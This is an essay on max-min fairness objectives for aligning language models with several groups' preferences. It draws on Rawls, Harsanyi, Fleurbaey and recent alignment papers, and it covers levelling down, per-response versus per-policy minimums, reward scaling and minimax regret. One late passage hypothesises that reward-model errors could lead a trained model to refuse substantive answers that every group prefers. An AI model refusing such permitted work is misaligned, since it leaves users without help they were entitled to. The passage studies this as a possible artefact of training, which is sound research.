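Rawls considers a version of this problem, in which it seems extraordinary that the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compares it with a difficulty for maximin as a rule for choosing between gambles. One gamble pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second because its worst result is slightly better. When n is 1,000, this means giving up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001 rather than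 risk getting 0. Rawls agrees that this choice is irrational when n is large enough.

Rawls answers that the difference principle was never meant for such abstract possibilities, because societies cannot shuffle benefits between people in every imaginable combination. The principle also takes effect only after two others, which guarantee equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He believes that under these conditions, in a competitive economy with open careers, the greater rewards of the better-off will mostly cover training or organisational needs that help everyone, and extreme disparities will not last.

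This reply depends on facts about economies that a developer cannot assume hold for language models. The max-min objective does not limit how much one group can lose for a small gain to another. Whether such steep trade-offs arise depends on what each group likes and what the model can learn to say, so a developer can only find out by measuring.

### Harsanyi's criticism

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that absolute priority for the worst-off gives unacceptable results. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with treatment. The second has terminal cancer, and treatment would extend their life by a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the second patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thinks it should go to the first,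 who would benefit much more. This is a steep trade-off rather than levelling down, because the second patient does gain from the treatment.

Harsanyi also attacks what he takes to be the reasoning behind the principle. Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or values. Harsanyi approves of the thought experiment but denies that rational people would judge each option by its worst possible result. Anyone who did would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York, because the flight there might crash. He thinks people should maximise their expected wellbeing instead. With an equal chance of belonging to either group, a person can expect 52.5 from (100, 5) and 5.1 from (5.1, 5.1).

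The argument about flying does not settle the matter. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) distinguishes maximin as a principle for distributing benefits from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the principle that do not depend on the rule. The pneumonia case needs a different answer. Rawls's answer, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, is that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it does not tell doctors how to treat patients.

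Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept". He argues that the example works just as well on a national scale, if a health service must choose between treating the patients who would benefit most and treating those who are most hopelessly ill. He also asks what number of people could mark the switch from one set of moral principles to another.

Harsanyi is right that size alone cannot determine whether the difference principle applies. But in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives a reason for restricting the principle that does not depend on size. The principle governs the basic structure, his term for the main institutions that determine how people cooperate and what they can claim in return. He contrasts this with dividing a given stock of goods among people with known wants who did not cooperate to produce it. There, he says, it is natural to share according to desires and needs, "or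 even to maximize the net balance of satisfaction". The single dose of antibiotic looks like such a case. Harsanyi's national health policy is harder for Rawls to set aside, since it is arguably part of the basic structure.

### From institutions to a model's answers

A developer choosing between policies with known group scores seems closer to the person dividing up a stock of goods than to the founders of a society. The analogy is inexact, because people who wrote the training text or rated answers helped produce the model. Still, Rawls warns against assuming in advance that principles for the basic structure will work elsewhere, and says they may fail for private associations. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) criticises fair machine learning researchers for borrowing principles meant for the basic structure, and adds that Rawls was describing an ideal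 society rather than setting rules for present conditions.

Two philosophers of technology think the principle applies more widely. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes the systems that make up the basic structure, so egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI that operates there. This argument fits a model that helps allocate public benefits better than one that consoles a bereaved user. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, goes further and applies the difference principle to individual algorithms. He argues that a society cannot live up to the principle if only its government tries to. He would reject a diagnostic system that was 99% accurate for well-off patients and no better than chance for the worst-off, even if it made more correct diagnoses in total. Many people would agree, but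 they could reach that verdict just by giving the worst-off some extra weight, so it does not show that the smallest gain to the worst-off should override any loss to others.

Even if Rawls's difference principle applies to algorithms, it may pick out a different group from the one a max-min objective protects. Rawls compares people's prospects of obtaining primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which people want whatever their other aims. Buijsman notes that the "worst-off" in a hospital could mean either the sickest patients or the poorest, and he thinks the poorest fit the difference principle better. The group with the lowest reward score could be healthy, prosperous users who are hard to please. Rawls's argument gives no reason to put them first, so a developer who does needs a separate justification.

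### A test for levelling down

Testing for levelling down requires a specific alternative policy and each group's score under both policies. Suppose the two groups' scores under the alternative are (8, 4). The table shows whether each of five possible results of max-min training counts as levelling down.

| Result of max-min training | Change from the alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | −1, −1 | Levelling down: the alternative strictly dominates |
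| (6, 4) | −2, 0 | Levelling down: the alternative weakly dominates |
| (5, 5) | −3, +1 | Trade-off |
| (4.1, 4.1) | −3.9, +0.1 | Steep trade-off, with 39 units lost for each unit gained |
| (8, 5) | 0, +1 | Improvement |

Neither equal scores nor a lower average establishes levelling down. A result like (6, 4) could come from a tie. A result like (7, 3) could not come from an exact max-min optimum if the alternative was available, so it points to a penalty, incomplete training, or a difference between the scores the developer optimised and those used for the comparison.

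To show that the max-min rule is responsible for levelling down, the comparison should use an alternative policy trained from the same starting model, with the same data and penalty, that differs only in how it combines the groups' scores. It also needs the same measure of how well each policy serves each group, preferably one that neither policy was trained to maximise. If this alternative does not dominate the max-min policy, another available policy still might.

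## Taking the minimum for each response or for the whole policy

A max-min objective can take its minimum at two points. The per-policy minimum averages each group's scores over all the answers a policy gives, then takes the lowest average. The proof that no available policy strictly dominates the max-min choice applies to this version. The per-response minimum scores each answer by the group that likes it least, then averages those scores. *Fair Prophets* (2026) compares the two orders in a problem of allocating a budget among people and calls the difference "not a cosmetic distinction". With the per-response minimum, a developer can choose a policy that is worse for every group than another available policy.

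### A worked example

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, *a*, *b* and *c*. In the example about loss, *a* might be a religious reply, *b* a secular one, and *c* noncommittal sympathy.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only c scores above zero for every group, so the per-response minimum is highest when the model always gives c. Each group then gets 4.

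The per-policy minimum is highest when the model gives a half the time and b half the time, so that each group's average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. No policy has a higher minimum, because the two groups' scores add up to 10 for a or b and only 8 for c. The per-response minimum therefore leaves both groups worse off in expectation, at (4, 4) instead of (5, 5).

This is easy to miss when comparing the answers one by one, because neither a nor b alone is better than c for both groups, but a mixture of the two is.

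### Adding the KL penalty

The result still holds with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time, and β = 2. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to exp(r/2). For the per-response minimum, r is the lower of the two groups' scores, so the weights are 1 for a, 1 for b and 7.4 for c. For the per-policy minimum, the best policy gives a and b equally often because the example is symmetric. The two groups then have equal scores, so the minimum equals the average, and r is 5 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c.

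| Policy | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Score for each group | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.67 | 0 |
| Per-response minimum | 11% | 11% | 79% | 4.21 | 0.43 |
| Per-policy minimum | 38% | 38% | 23% | 4.77 | 0.02 |

Training on the per-response minimum leaves both groups worse off than before. The penalty cannot be the cause, since it keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which both groups prefer. Averaging the two groups' scores would produce the same policy here as the per-policy minimum, given the same starting model, data and penalty. The per-response minimum is therefore responsible for the loss, according to the earlier test for levelling down.

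### When the compromise is better

Choosing c is a problem because its score is low, not because it is in the middle. If both groups scored c at 6, both objectives would select it, and each group would get 6 instead of the 5 it could expect from the mixture. If both scored c at 1, the per-policy minimum would still favour the mixture, but the per-response minimum would favour c, since 1 is more than 0. Each group would then lose four-fifths of the 5 it could have expected. Without a penalty, always giving c is levelling down whenever its score is below 5.

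Whether a middling answer passes that mark depends on how quickly people's satisfaction falls as an answer moves away from their ideal. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, consider two people who live two units apart and must share one facility. Each person's dissatisfaction equals their distance from it. Building it halfway gives each of them a dissatisfaction of 1. Flipping a coin to decide whose home gets it gives each person either 0 or 2, which also averages 1. The compromise and the coin flip tie because dissatisfaction rises in proportion to distance.

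In the a/b/c example, satisfaction falls by 6 points from a group's favourite answer to the compromise, and by only 4 more from the compromise to the other group's favourite. Most of the satisfaction comes from getting the favourite itself, so mixing the two favourites does better than always giving the compromise. Someone who wants a reply to affirm their faith may have preferences like this. But someone who mainly wants to avoid being offended might score the three answers 10, 8 and 0, and would be better off with the compromise.

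### The average of the minimums

Write r_A(y) and r_B(y) for the two groups' scores for answer y, and E for the average over the answers a policy gives. For every policy:

E[min(r_A(y), r_B(y))] ≤ min(E[r_A(y)], E[r_B(y)])

The proof takes three steps:

1. For any single answer, the lower of the two scores is at most group A's score.
2. Averaging over answers, the average lower score is therefore at most group A's average. The same reasoning applies to group B.
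3. So the average lower score is at most the lower of the two averages.

The argument works for any number of groups and for averages over many prompts. Barak and Talgam-Cohen state the same result for costs, as a case of Jensen's inequality. The expected maximum cost is never below the maximum expected cost.

The two sides are equal when the same group has the lowest or tied-lowest score on every answer the policy gives. Otherwise the left side is lower. Always giving c yields 4 on both sides, while the even mixture of a and b yields 0 on the left and 5 on the right. Every group's average score is at least as high as the average per-response minimum, so a low per-response minimum is not evidence that any group is doing badly overall.

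### Judging prospects and judging outcomes

Welfare economists have long disagreed about the same choice of order. An egalitarian can judge how good each person's prospect is, meaning the possible outcomes for that person and their probabilities, or how people fare in each possible outcome. Economists call the first judgment ex ante and the second ex post. The per-policy minimum is an ex ante rule, and the per-response minimum is an ex post one.

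A 1967 example by the economist Peter Diamond supports looking at prospects. In the version in Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), only one of two people, Ann and Bob, can have a prize worth 4. Diamond thought it better to flip a coin than to give Ann the prize, because the coin gives Bob a chance. Flipping the coin raises the lowest expected score from 0 to 2, but the lowest final score is 0 either way. Fleurbaey replies that if having had a fair chance matters, the final scores should already include it.

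Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give a case that favours looking at outcomes. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second leaves one child with excellent vision (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child has an equal chance of either result. Each child's expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825, so a guardian concerned only with one child's interests would choose it. The ex ante Pareto principle, under which one should choose the option with the highest expected utility for every person, also favours it.

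Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the first medicine. If she knew that Bill would be the one left at 0.65, she ought to choose it for his sake, because raising the worse-off child to 0.8 matters more than raising the other from 0.8 to 1. The same holds if she knew it would be Adam. She can work this out in advance, and someone who knows they would rightly prefer the same option whatever they learned should choose it now. On this argument, the guardians' agreement carries little weight because it depends on their not knowing which child will lose.

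The first medicine corresponds to the bland answer c, and the second to the mixture of a and b. So some philosophers would defend, on principle, a choice that makes both groups worse off in expectation. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that the argument works equally well for prioritarians, who need not think equality good in itself.

The same conflict arises with other numbers. Fleurbaey relies on a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a rule ranks prospects by the expected value of some social score, and also respects unanimous preferences between prospects, the social score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The per-response minimum is the expected value of a social score that is not a weighted sum, so it must in some cases override a unanimous preference. Myerson (1981) reaches a related result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*.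 Only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition, which has a natural interpretation in terms of whether society assesses welfare before or after uncertainty resolves.

The per-policy minimum respects unanimity but is odd in a different way. It ranks both always giving a and always giving b below always giving c. Yet it ranks a coin flip between a and b above always giving c, although the flip is certain to produce a or b. Fleurbaey considers this kind of verdict irrational. He imagines a change in climate that will badly harm either the tropics or the extreme latitudes. If each person's chance of gaining offsets their risk of losing, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless, while knowing that the result will be terrible whichever region suffers.

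Fleurbaey prefers a class of ex post rules that follow unanimous preferences whenever everyone shares the same fate. The per-response minimum has this property, and it is the first step of a leximin rule he analyses. But he identifies a case that such rules handle badly. Suppose Bob will have 2 whatever happens, and Ann can either have 2 for certain or flip a coin for 5 or 0. The gamble is worth 2.5 to Ann and makes no difference to Bob. The lowest score is 2 if she wins and 0 if she loses. This averages 1, which is less than the certain 2, so the per-response minimum rejects the gamble. In the case of Adam and Bill, caution at least protects whichever child would have lost to the other. Here it denies Ann a gamble she has reason to want without helping Bob. The same situation would arise for a language model if one group were indifferent between all the available answers.

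### The case for protecting each answer

Each user receives only one reply. Under the even mixture, half of the users in each group get a reply they score at 0, so the group's average of 5 does not reflect what any user experiences. A bereaved religious user who receives an unwelcome secular reply is no better off because somebody else received a prayer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue more generally that having had a chance at a good outcome does not compensate a person who misses out on it, even if the chance makes the result fairer. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds that randomised decision policies bring their largest gains under egalitarian objectives, but adds that designers must still ask whether randomising is morally acceptable.

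With thousands of users, a developer can also predict that about half will end up at 10 and half at 0, but not which users will be in each half. Someone who gives enough weight to the people who end up worst off could reasonably prefer that every user get 4. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss a real decision with this structure. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, even though screening would have greatly helped the few with undiagnosed cancer.

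This is a good argument for protecting individual users, but it gives less support to a rule about groups. Both groups average 5 under the mixture, so neither group as a whole has a complaint. The comparison with Teresa is also imperfect, because her choice determines what happens to both children, while a reply in a private chat reaches one person. If a user in group A receives answer a, nobody in group B has to read it, so group B's score of 0 for that answer is not a loss to anyone. For a single user whose group is unknown, the mixture is a gamble on that user's own behalf, with an expected score of 5 instead of a certain 4. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when only one person's interests are at stake. They also allow that someone acting as a person's agent may have good reason to do what that person would prefer, and a chatbot answering a question is arguably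 closer to an agent than to a stranger distributing medicine.

The per-response minimum suits texts that both groups will read, such as a public notice or a joint statement, because the same text affects everyone. But researchers do not always use it for such texts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses each person's expected utility to evaluate a policy that generates statements at random.

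### Users who ask many questions

Most of the defence depends on each user receiving a single answer. If a user instead asks several questions with the same pattern of scores, and the model flips a new coin each time to choose between a and b, the user's average score is more likely to be close to 5 the more questions they ask.

| Questions asked | Chance of averaging below 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
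| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 2% |

The model does not need to randomise. If it answers the first of two questions with a and the second with b, every user who asks both gets 10 once and 0 once, and so is guaranteed an average of 5. Maximising the minimum for each response would produce the bland answer, which gives them 4 both times. If the average is what matters to these users, the bland answer leaves them all worse off in fact, not only in expectation. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle now counts against that answer, because a fully informed developer would choose to alternate.

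Wojtowicz and colleagues take this broader view by measuring each person's welfare as an average over all the queries a deployed model will face. They also study rules that hold a separate vote on each query, which give people no incentive to misreport their preferences. The per-response minimum can give groups such an incentive, because it depends on how strongly they say they feel. If group A falsely reported scores of −5 for b and −1 for c, the rule would select a.

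Averaging over questions is reasonable only if a good answer to one can make up for a bad answer to another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends averaging first when a user benefits from many runs of a policy, and judging each run separately when only one run matters to the user. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) object that both can matter in the same problem. Their example is a work schedule for people who handle toxic substances. One large dose can injure a worker within a day, while small doses cause harm over months, so an employer has to limit both.

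A user can tolerate an occasional reply in the wrong style if most replies suit them, but ten good recipes may not make up for a callous reply about a death. Taking the minimum for each response is therefore easier to defend for answers that could seriously hurt or offend someone than for ordinary differences in taste. Good and bad replies also won't average out for each user if the model's choices are linked across questions. If each group were split evenly between users who always got response a and users who always got response b, half of each group would average 0 however many questions they asked.

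### Which methods use which minimum

MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses the per-policy minimum. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward over prompts and answers, and updates the model towards that group's reward. In the a/b/c example, an update for group A makes answer a more likely and leaves group B worst off, so the next update makes answer b more likely. Theorists often judge policies by averages too. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, treat a policy as a lottery over answers and measure its welfare by average utility.

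In practice a developer must estimate each group's average from a sample of answers, and with a small sample, taking the minimum for the whole policy becomes more like taking it for each response. If the model gives a and b equally often, the lower of the two groups' averages is about 3.8 on average in a sample of ten answers and about 4.6 in a sample of a hundred. A developer who maximised the minimum within batches of ten would still prefer c, which scores 4 in every batch.

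Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, test a per-response minimum. Each group scores the model's answers without sharing its data, and a central server combines the scores. Under their "min" option, the server takes the lowest reward from any group separately for each question and trains the model on it. This suits standard reinforcement learning, which needs one number per answer. They acknowledge that the option may be "overly conservative". It is one end of a range of rules, from the minimum through the average to the maximum, that they take from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024).

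The groups in their task are countries, and in one version the model answers a survey question by listing a probability for each option. Unlike in the a/b/c example, a single answer can therefore express a mixture. Suppose everyone in one country picks the first of two options and everyone in another picks the second. If the reward is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, an answer of 50% for each option scores 0.71 with both countries. Choosing between the two extreme answers by coin flip would average only 0.5 with each. The compromise is better for both countries, so taking the minimum for each response does no harm in this case.

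In another version, the model ranks the options, and one of the rewards is 1 for matching a country's ranking exactly and 0 otherwise. If two countries rank the options differently, no answer can match both, so the per-response minimum is always 0 and training on that question cannot favour one answer over another. Alternating between the two rankings would give each country an average of 0.5. Results for the "min" option therefore depend heavily on the type of answer and reward, and results for lists of probabilities may not carry over to ordinary written replies.

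*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) also combines rewards question by question during training. But to report how well a method serves the worst-off group, it averages each group's rewards over all questions and then takes the minimum. Training can therefore raise the per-response minimum while lowering the reported score. In the a/b/c example, moving from the even mixture to c would raise the per-response minimum from 0 to 4 and lower the per-policy minimum from 5 to 4.

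## What a group's score measures

However a developer takes the minimum, training compares one group's score with another's. A 4 from religious users therefore has to mean roughly the same as a 4 from secular users, or the group with the lowest score may not be the one the model serves worst. The pairwise choices used to train reward models do not establish that scores are comparable across groups.

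### What pairwise choices leave open

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the gap between two rewards, so adding 10 to all of a group's scores changes no predicted choice. Comparison data therefore cannot show whether those scores belong around 0 or around 10. If a developer trains a separate reward model for each group, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, each model's scores have their own arbitrary constant.

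The size of the gap between two answers' scores measures how consistently a group chooses the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.7 means that the group chooses it 67% of the time, and a gap of 7 means 99.9%. The model treats choices that go against the ranking as noise, and Halpern and colleagues explain that its formula follows from assuming a particular shape for that noise. Two groups may care equally about an answer, but if one group's raters click carelessly, its gaps will be smaller. People can also be perfectly consistent about things that hardly matter to them. Brodkey and colleagues point out that as choices become more certain, they stop revealing how strongly people feel. If a group always picks the shorter of two answers, a larger gap always fits the data slightly better, so the learned gap depends on when training stops.

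With a single reward model, much of this is harmless. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that, without a penalty, two rewards that rank the answers in the same order have the same best policies. A KL penalty makes the scale matter, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten, but adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change the best policy. In a max-min objective, both the scale and the constant can determine which group counts as worst off.

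Welfare economists know this as the problem of interpersonal comparison. Sen (1999) explains in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that votes show how each person ranks the alternatives but give no direct way to compare people's well-being. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining such rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen showed that measuring each person's utility on a finer scale of their own does not remove the impossibility, but that judging who is better off than whom does, even without knowing by how much.

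A max-min rule requires comparing different people's levels of well-being. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) lists the changes of scale that leave each rule's ranking unchanged. The max-min ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation that applies equally to everyone, such as doubling all the scores, but it can change if only one person's scores double.

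Sen thinks we can make partial comparisons between people without putting everybody's utility on one exact scale. For example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Similarly, a developer might have good grounds for saying that a model serves one group much worse than another, but not for acting on the difference between scores of 0.9 and 1.0.

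Sen also warns that persistently deprived people may adjust their desires to what seems feasible, so that satisfaction measures understate how badly off they are. If a group has come to expect poor answers and rates them generously, a max-min objective could fail to identify it as the worst-off.

### A rescaling and a small error

Suppose a developer scores how well a bland answer and a rich one serve each of two groups. The table shows the max-min choice for the original scores and for three changes to them. None of the changes affects how either group ranks the answers or any mixture of them.

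| Scores | Bland answer (group 1, group 2) | Rich answer (group 1, group 2) | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0, 2 | 0.9, 9 | Bland |
| Group 2's scores divided by ten | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | Rich |
| 10 added to group 1's scores | 11.0, 2 | 10.9, 9 | Rich |
| Each group's scores stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Each half the time |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing group 2's scores by ten means that its raters choose the rich answer 67% of the time instead of 99.9%. So group 2 would get the answer it wants if its raters were less consistent. Stretching every group's scores to the same range gives group 1's slight preference as much weight as group 2's strong one, even though the adjustment looks neutral.

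Suppose the original scores are correct except that group 1's true score for the rich answer is 1.2, not 0.9. Both groups prefer the rich answer, yet the max-min choice is still the bland one. The groups end up with true scores of (1.0, 2) when they could have had (1.2, 9). An error of 0.3 has caused levelling down. The no-domination proof still holds, but only for the measured scores.

Errors like this are easy to make. If the true gap is 0.2, group 1 chooses the rich answer 55% of the time. In a sample of 100 comparisons, there is about a one in seven chance that most choices favour the bland answer, which is enough to reverse the result.

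If no score is off by more than ε, each policy's lowest score is also off by at most ε. The policy with the highest measured minimum therefore has a true minimum within 2ε of the best available. In the example, this limit is 0.6 and the actual loss in the minimum is 0.2. The limit does not apply to the other groups' scores, and group 2 loses 7.

### Groups with a low ceiling

A group can also have the lowest score because nothing the model does would raise it much. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a simple example using losses, so the worst-off group is the one with the highest loss. A model must guess one number for two sources of data, and its loss is the squared error. The first source always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no guess can bring the average loss on that source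 below 0.25.

| Guess | Loss on the steady source | Loss on the noisy source | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Minimising the highest loss selects 0.6. The noisy source gains 0.03 and the steady one loses 0.21. By the earlier test, this is a steep trade-off, not levelling down, but the noisy source determines the result mainly because it is noisy.

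*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to minimise the highest loss of any group, giving more weight to groups whose losses have accumulated fastest. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. This doesn't avoid the problem of comparing groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO still contains an implicit reward and has no theory of whose preferences count.

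The usual loss for predicting a choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. If a group's raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, a model that predicts this split exactly still has an average loss of 0.67. For a group that splits 95 to 5, the lowest possible average loss is 0.20. The first group therefore counts as worse off until the second group's loss rises above 0.67, when the model predicts the second group's choices little better than guessing would.

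Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may be harder to learn than others, and that a max-min objective "might be overly conservative". Their model is told which group it is answering and can give each group a different answer, so the groups compete for influence over training rather than over a shared reply.

When each group has its own reward model, inconsistent choices narrow the range of a group's rewards, so the group's average reward barely changes as the policy improves. If that average is also the lowest, the max-min objective gives a developer little reason to improve the answers for anyone else.

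Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) encountered the low-ceiling problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, when they trained language models on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews. They sorted the sentences by topic and concentrated training on the topics with the highest loss. Because news is inherently harder to predict than reviews, training focused almost entirely on news and neglected the reviews, where the model had more room to improve.

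### Comparing each group with its own best

Agarwal and Zhang's remedy is minimax regret. For each group, the developer finds the best score any available policy could give that group and subtracts the group's score under the policy being considered. The developer then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the guessing example, 0.3 falls short by 0.03 on the noisy source, while 0.6 falls short by 0.21 on the steady one, so minimax regret selects 0.3.

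Oren and colleagues apply the same idea by subtracting an estimate of each topic's difficulty from its loss. The estimate comes from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. When reviews made up a tenth of the training text, ordinary training gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 43 on reviews, and the new method reduced it by 5.5 points. Without the subtraction, the method again concentrated on news and did worse on reviews.

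In the two-group example with the original scores, the bland answer leaves group 2 short by 7, and the rich answer leaves group 1 short by 0.1. Minimax regret therefore selects the rich answer, or gives it about 99% of the time if the policy can mix the two. This avoids nearly all of the levelling down, even though the error in group 1's score remains. Minimax regret also keeps the no-domination guarantee for measured scores, because a policy better for every group would have a smaller shortfall for every group.

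Using shortfalls removes the problem of the arbitrary constant, since adding 10 to all of a group's scores also raises its best score by 10 and leaves the shortfall unchanged. Scale is still a problem, because dividing group 2's scores by ten shrinks its shortfall from 7 to 0.7, and the best mixture then gives the rich answer only 88% of the time. Brodkey and colleagues instead divide a group's best attainable score by the score it gets. Changing the scale doesn't affect this ratio, but adding a constant does.

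Blackorby and Bossert review a theorem showing that no rule of the ordinary kind solves the problem completely. Such a rule ranks two outcomes using only people's scores in those outcomes, treats everyone alike and counts a gain for everyone as an improvement. Any such rule will sometimes change its ranking when each person's scale and constant may change separately. Minimax regret is not a rule of this kind, because its ranking of two policies also depends on which other policies are available.

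A drawback of that dependence is that adding a policy can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new policy is not selected. Suppose policy X scores (6, 4) and policy Y scores (3, 5). The largest shortfall is 1 for X and 3 for Y, so minimax regret selects X. Now add a third policy, Z, that scores (0, 9). Group 2's best score rises to 9, and the largest shortfalls become 5 for X, 4 for Y and 6 for Z, so minimax regret now selects Y. A max-min rule selects X both times.

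Agarwal and Zhang give a case in which they think minimax regret arguably makes the wrong choice. Three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (just over 0.5, 0.4) on two groups. Minimax regret selects the second model because the first model gives the first group a loss of 0. Compared with the third model, the second barely helps the first group and more than doubles the second group's loss. Minimising the highest group loss selects the third model.

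Minimax regret also gives no priority to people who are badly off in absolute terms. A group that scores 2 out of a possible 3 has a smaller shortfall than one that scores 8 out of a possible 10. Ranking the groups this way is reasonable if the first group's ceiling is low because its raters choose at random, but much less so if the ceiling is low because the starting model performs poorly in the group's language. Minimax regret then treats the effects of past neglect as fixed.

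The developer has to estimate each group's best score, and a mistake can bring back the original problem. If the developer wrongly believed that group 1 could reach 10, its shortfall would be 9 for the bland answer and 9.1 for the rich one. Group 1 would again determine the choice, and the bland answer would win.

### Errors under heavy optimisation

The errors discussed so far are set before training begins, but training makes them worse by moving the policy towards answers that a reward model overrates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies a mismatch between how developers fit the reward and how they use it. They fit it to comparisons between given answers but then use it to train a policy, and the resulting policy may be suboptimal.

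Suppose a hundred possible answers are each worth 5 to a group, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest learned score will average about 7.5, but the answer that gets it is still worth only 5. If the answers differ in quality, an overrated answer worth 4 can outscore an accurately rated one worth 6.

A max-min objective changes which reward model's errors matter. If one group has the lowest score throughout, training effectively uses only that group's reward model. That model may be the least accurate, since a group with a ninth as many comparisons typically has errors three times as large. But when several groups have similar scores, an answer has to score well with all of them, which makes errors harder to exploit. With two groups and independent errors of the same size as before, the highest minimum score among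 the hundred answers averages about 6.4 instead of 7.5.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyses an egalitarian objective that uses a pessimistic estimate of each party's welfare to account for uncertainty in the learned rewards. This discourages answers for which the data provide little information. It could also make small groups look worse off than they are, because having less data about a group increases the uncertainty and so lowers the estimate.

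Errors in the reward models might also lead a learner to refuse too often. Refusals are similar whatever the topic, so every group's reward model might give them a similar, middling score with little error. Suppose ten groups all score a refusal at 4, and a substantive answer is truly worth 5 to each of them. If the ten reward models make independent errors about the substantive answer with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of its ten scores averages about 3.5. A learner that maximised the minimum score would then tend to refuse, although every group would prefer the answer. With only two groups, the lowest score averages 4.4, and the learner would usually answer.

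This is a hypothesis, and training reliably favours the refusal only if some group's reward model underrates nearly all substantive answers. That could happen on a sensitive topic where the group's few raters disliked the samples they saw. If the errors instead vary independently from one answer to the next, training can find a substantive answer that happens to score well with every reward model. Among a hundred candidates, the best minimum across ten groups averages about 4.7, which is higher than the refusal's score. If the minimum is taken per policy, independent errors also tend to average out over many prompts. High refusal rates after max-min training would not confirm the hypothesis by themselves, since other parts of safety training also produce refusals.

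### Who draws the groups

All these problems depend on how the developer divides people up. Ramesh and colleagues note that the groups in their method can also be tasks or subjects, such as mathematics and physics. A max-min objective then protects the hardest subject rather than any group of people.

Groups can also consist largely of noise. When Oren and colleagues removed the topics and let any set of sentences count as a group, perplexity on reviews rose above 80, because the worst-off group could consist entirely of garbled sentences. Similarly, when a method infers groups of raters from their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, raters who clicked at random might form a group that no policy could serve well.

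Broad groups have the opposite fault, since they can hide people whom the model serves badly. Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating pairwise choices from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. A single policy learned from everyone's choices gave higher average satisfaction than picking a coffee at random, but lower satisfaction for several groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and expertise. For the worst-served group, the best attainable satisfaction was on average 1.28 times what the pooled policy gave it, compared with 1.12 times for the random pick.

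Data collected separately for a group can still hide a minority within it. Brodkey and colleagues use a construction by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang in which every comparison splits 50–50, although one answer is better on average. In one version, 17% of a group value that answer at 1 and every alternative at 0, while the other 83% value it at 0 and the alternatives at 0.1. In a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies these differences by 4, the minority choose the answer 98% of the time and the majority 40% of the time, or 50% overall. The group looks indifferent, but the answer gives it about twice as much satisfaction on average as any alternative.

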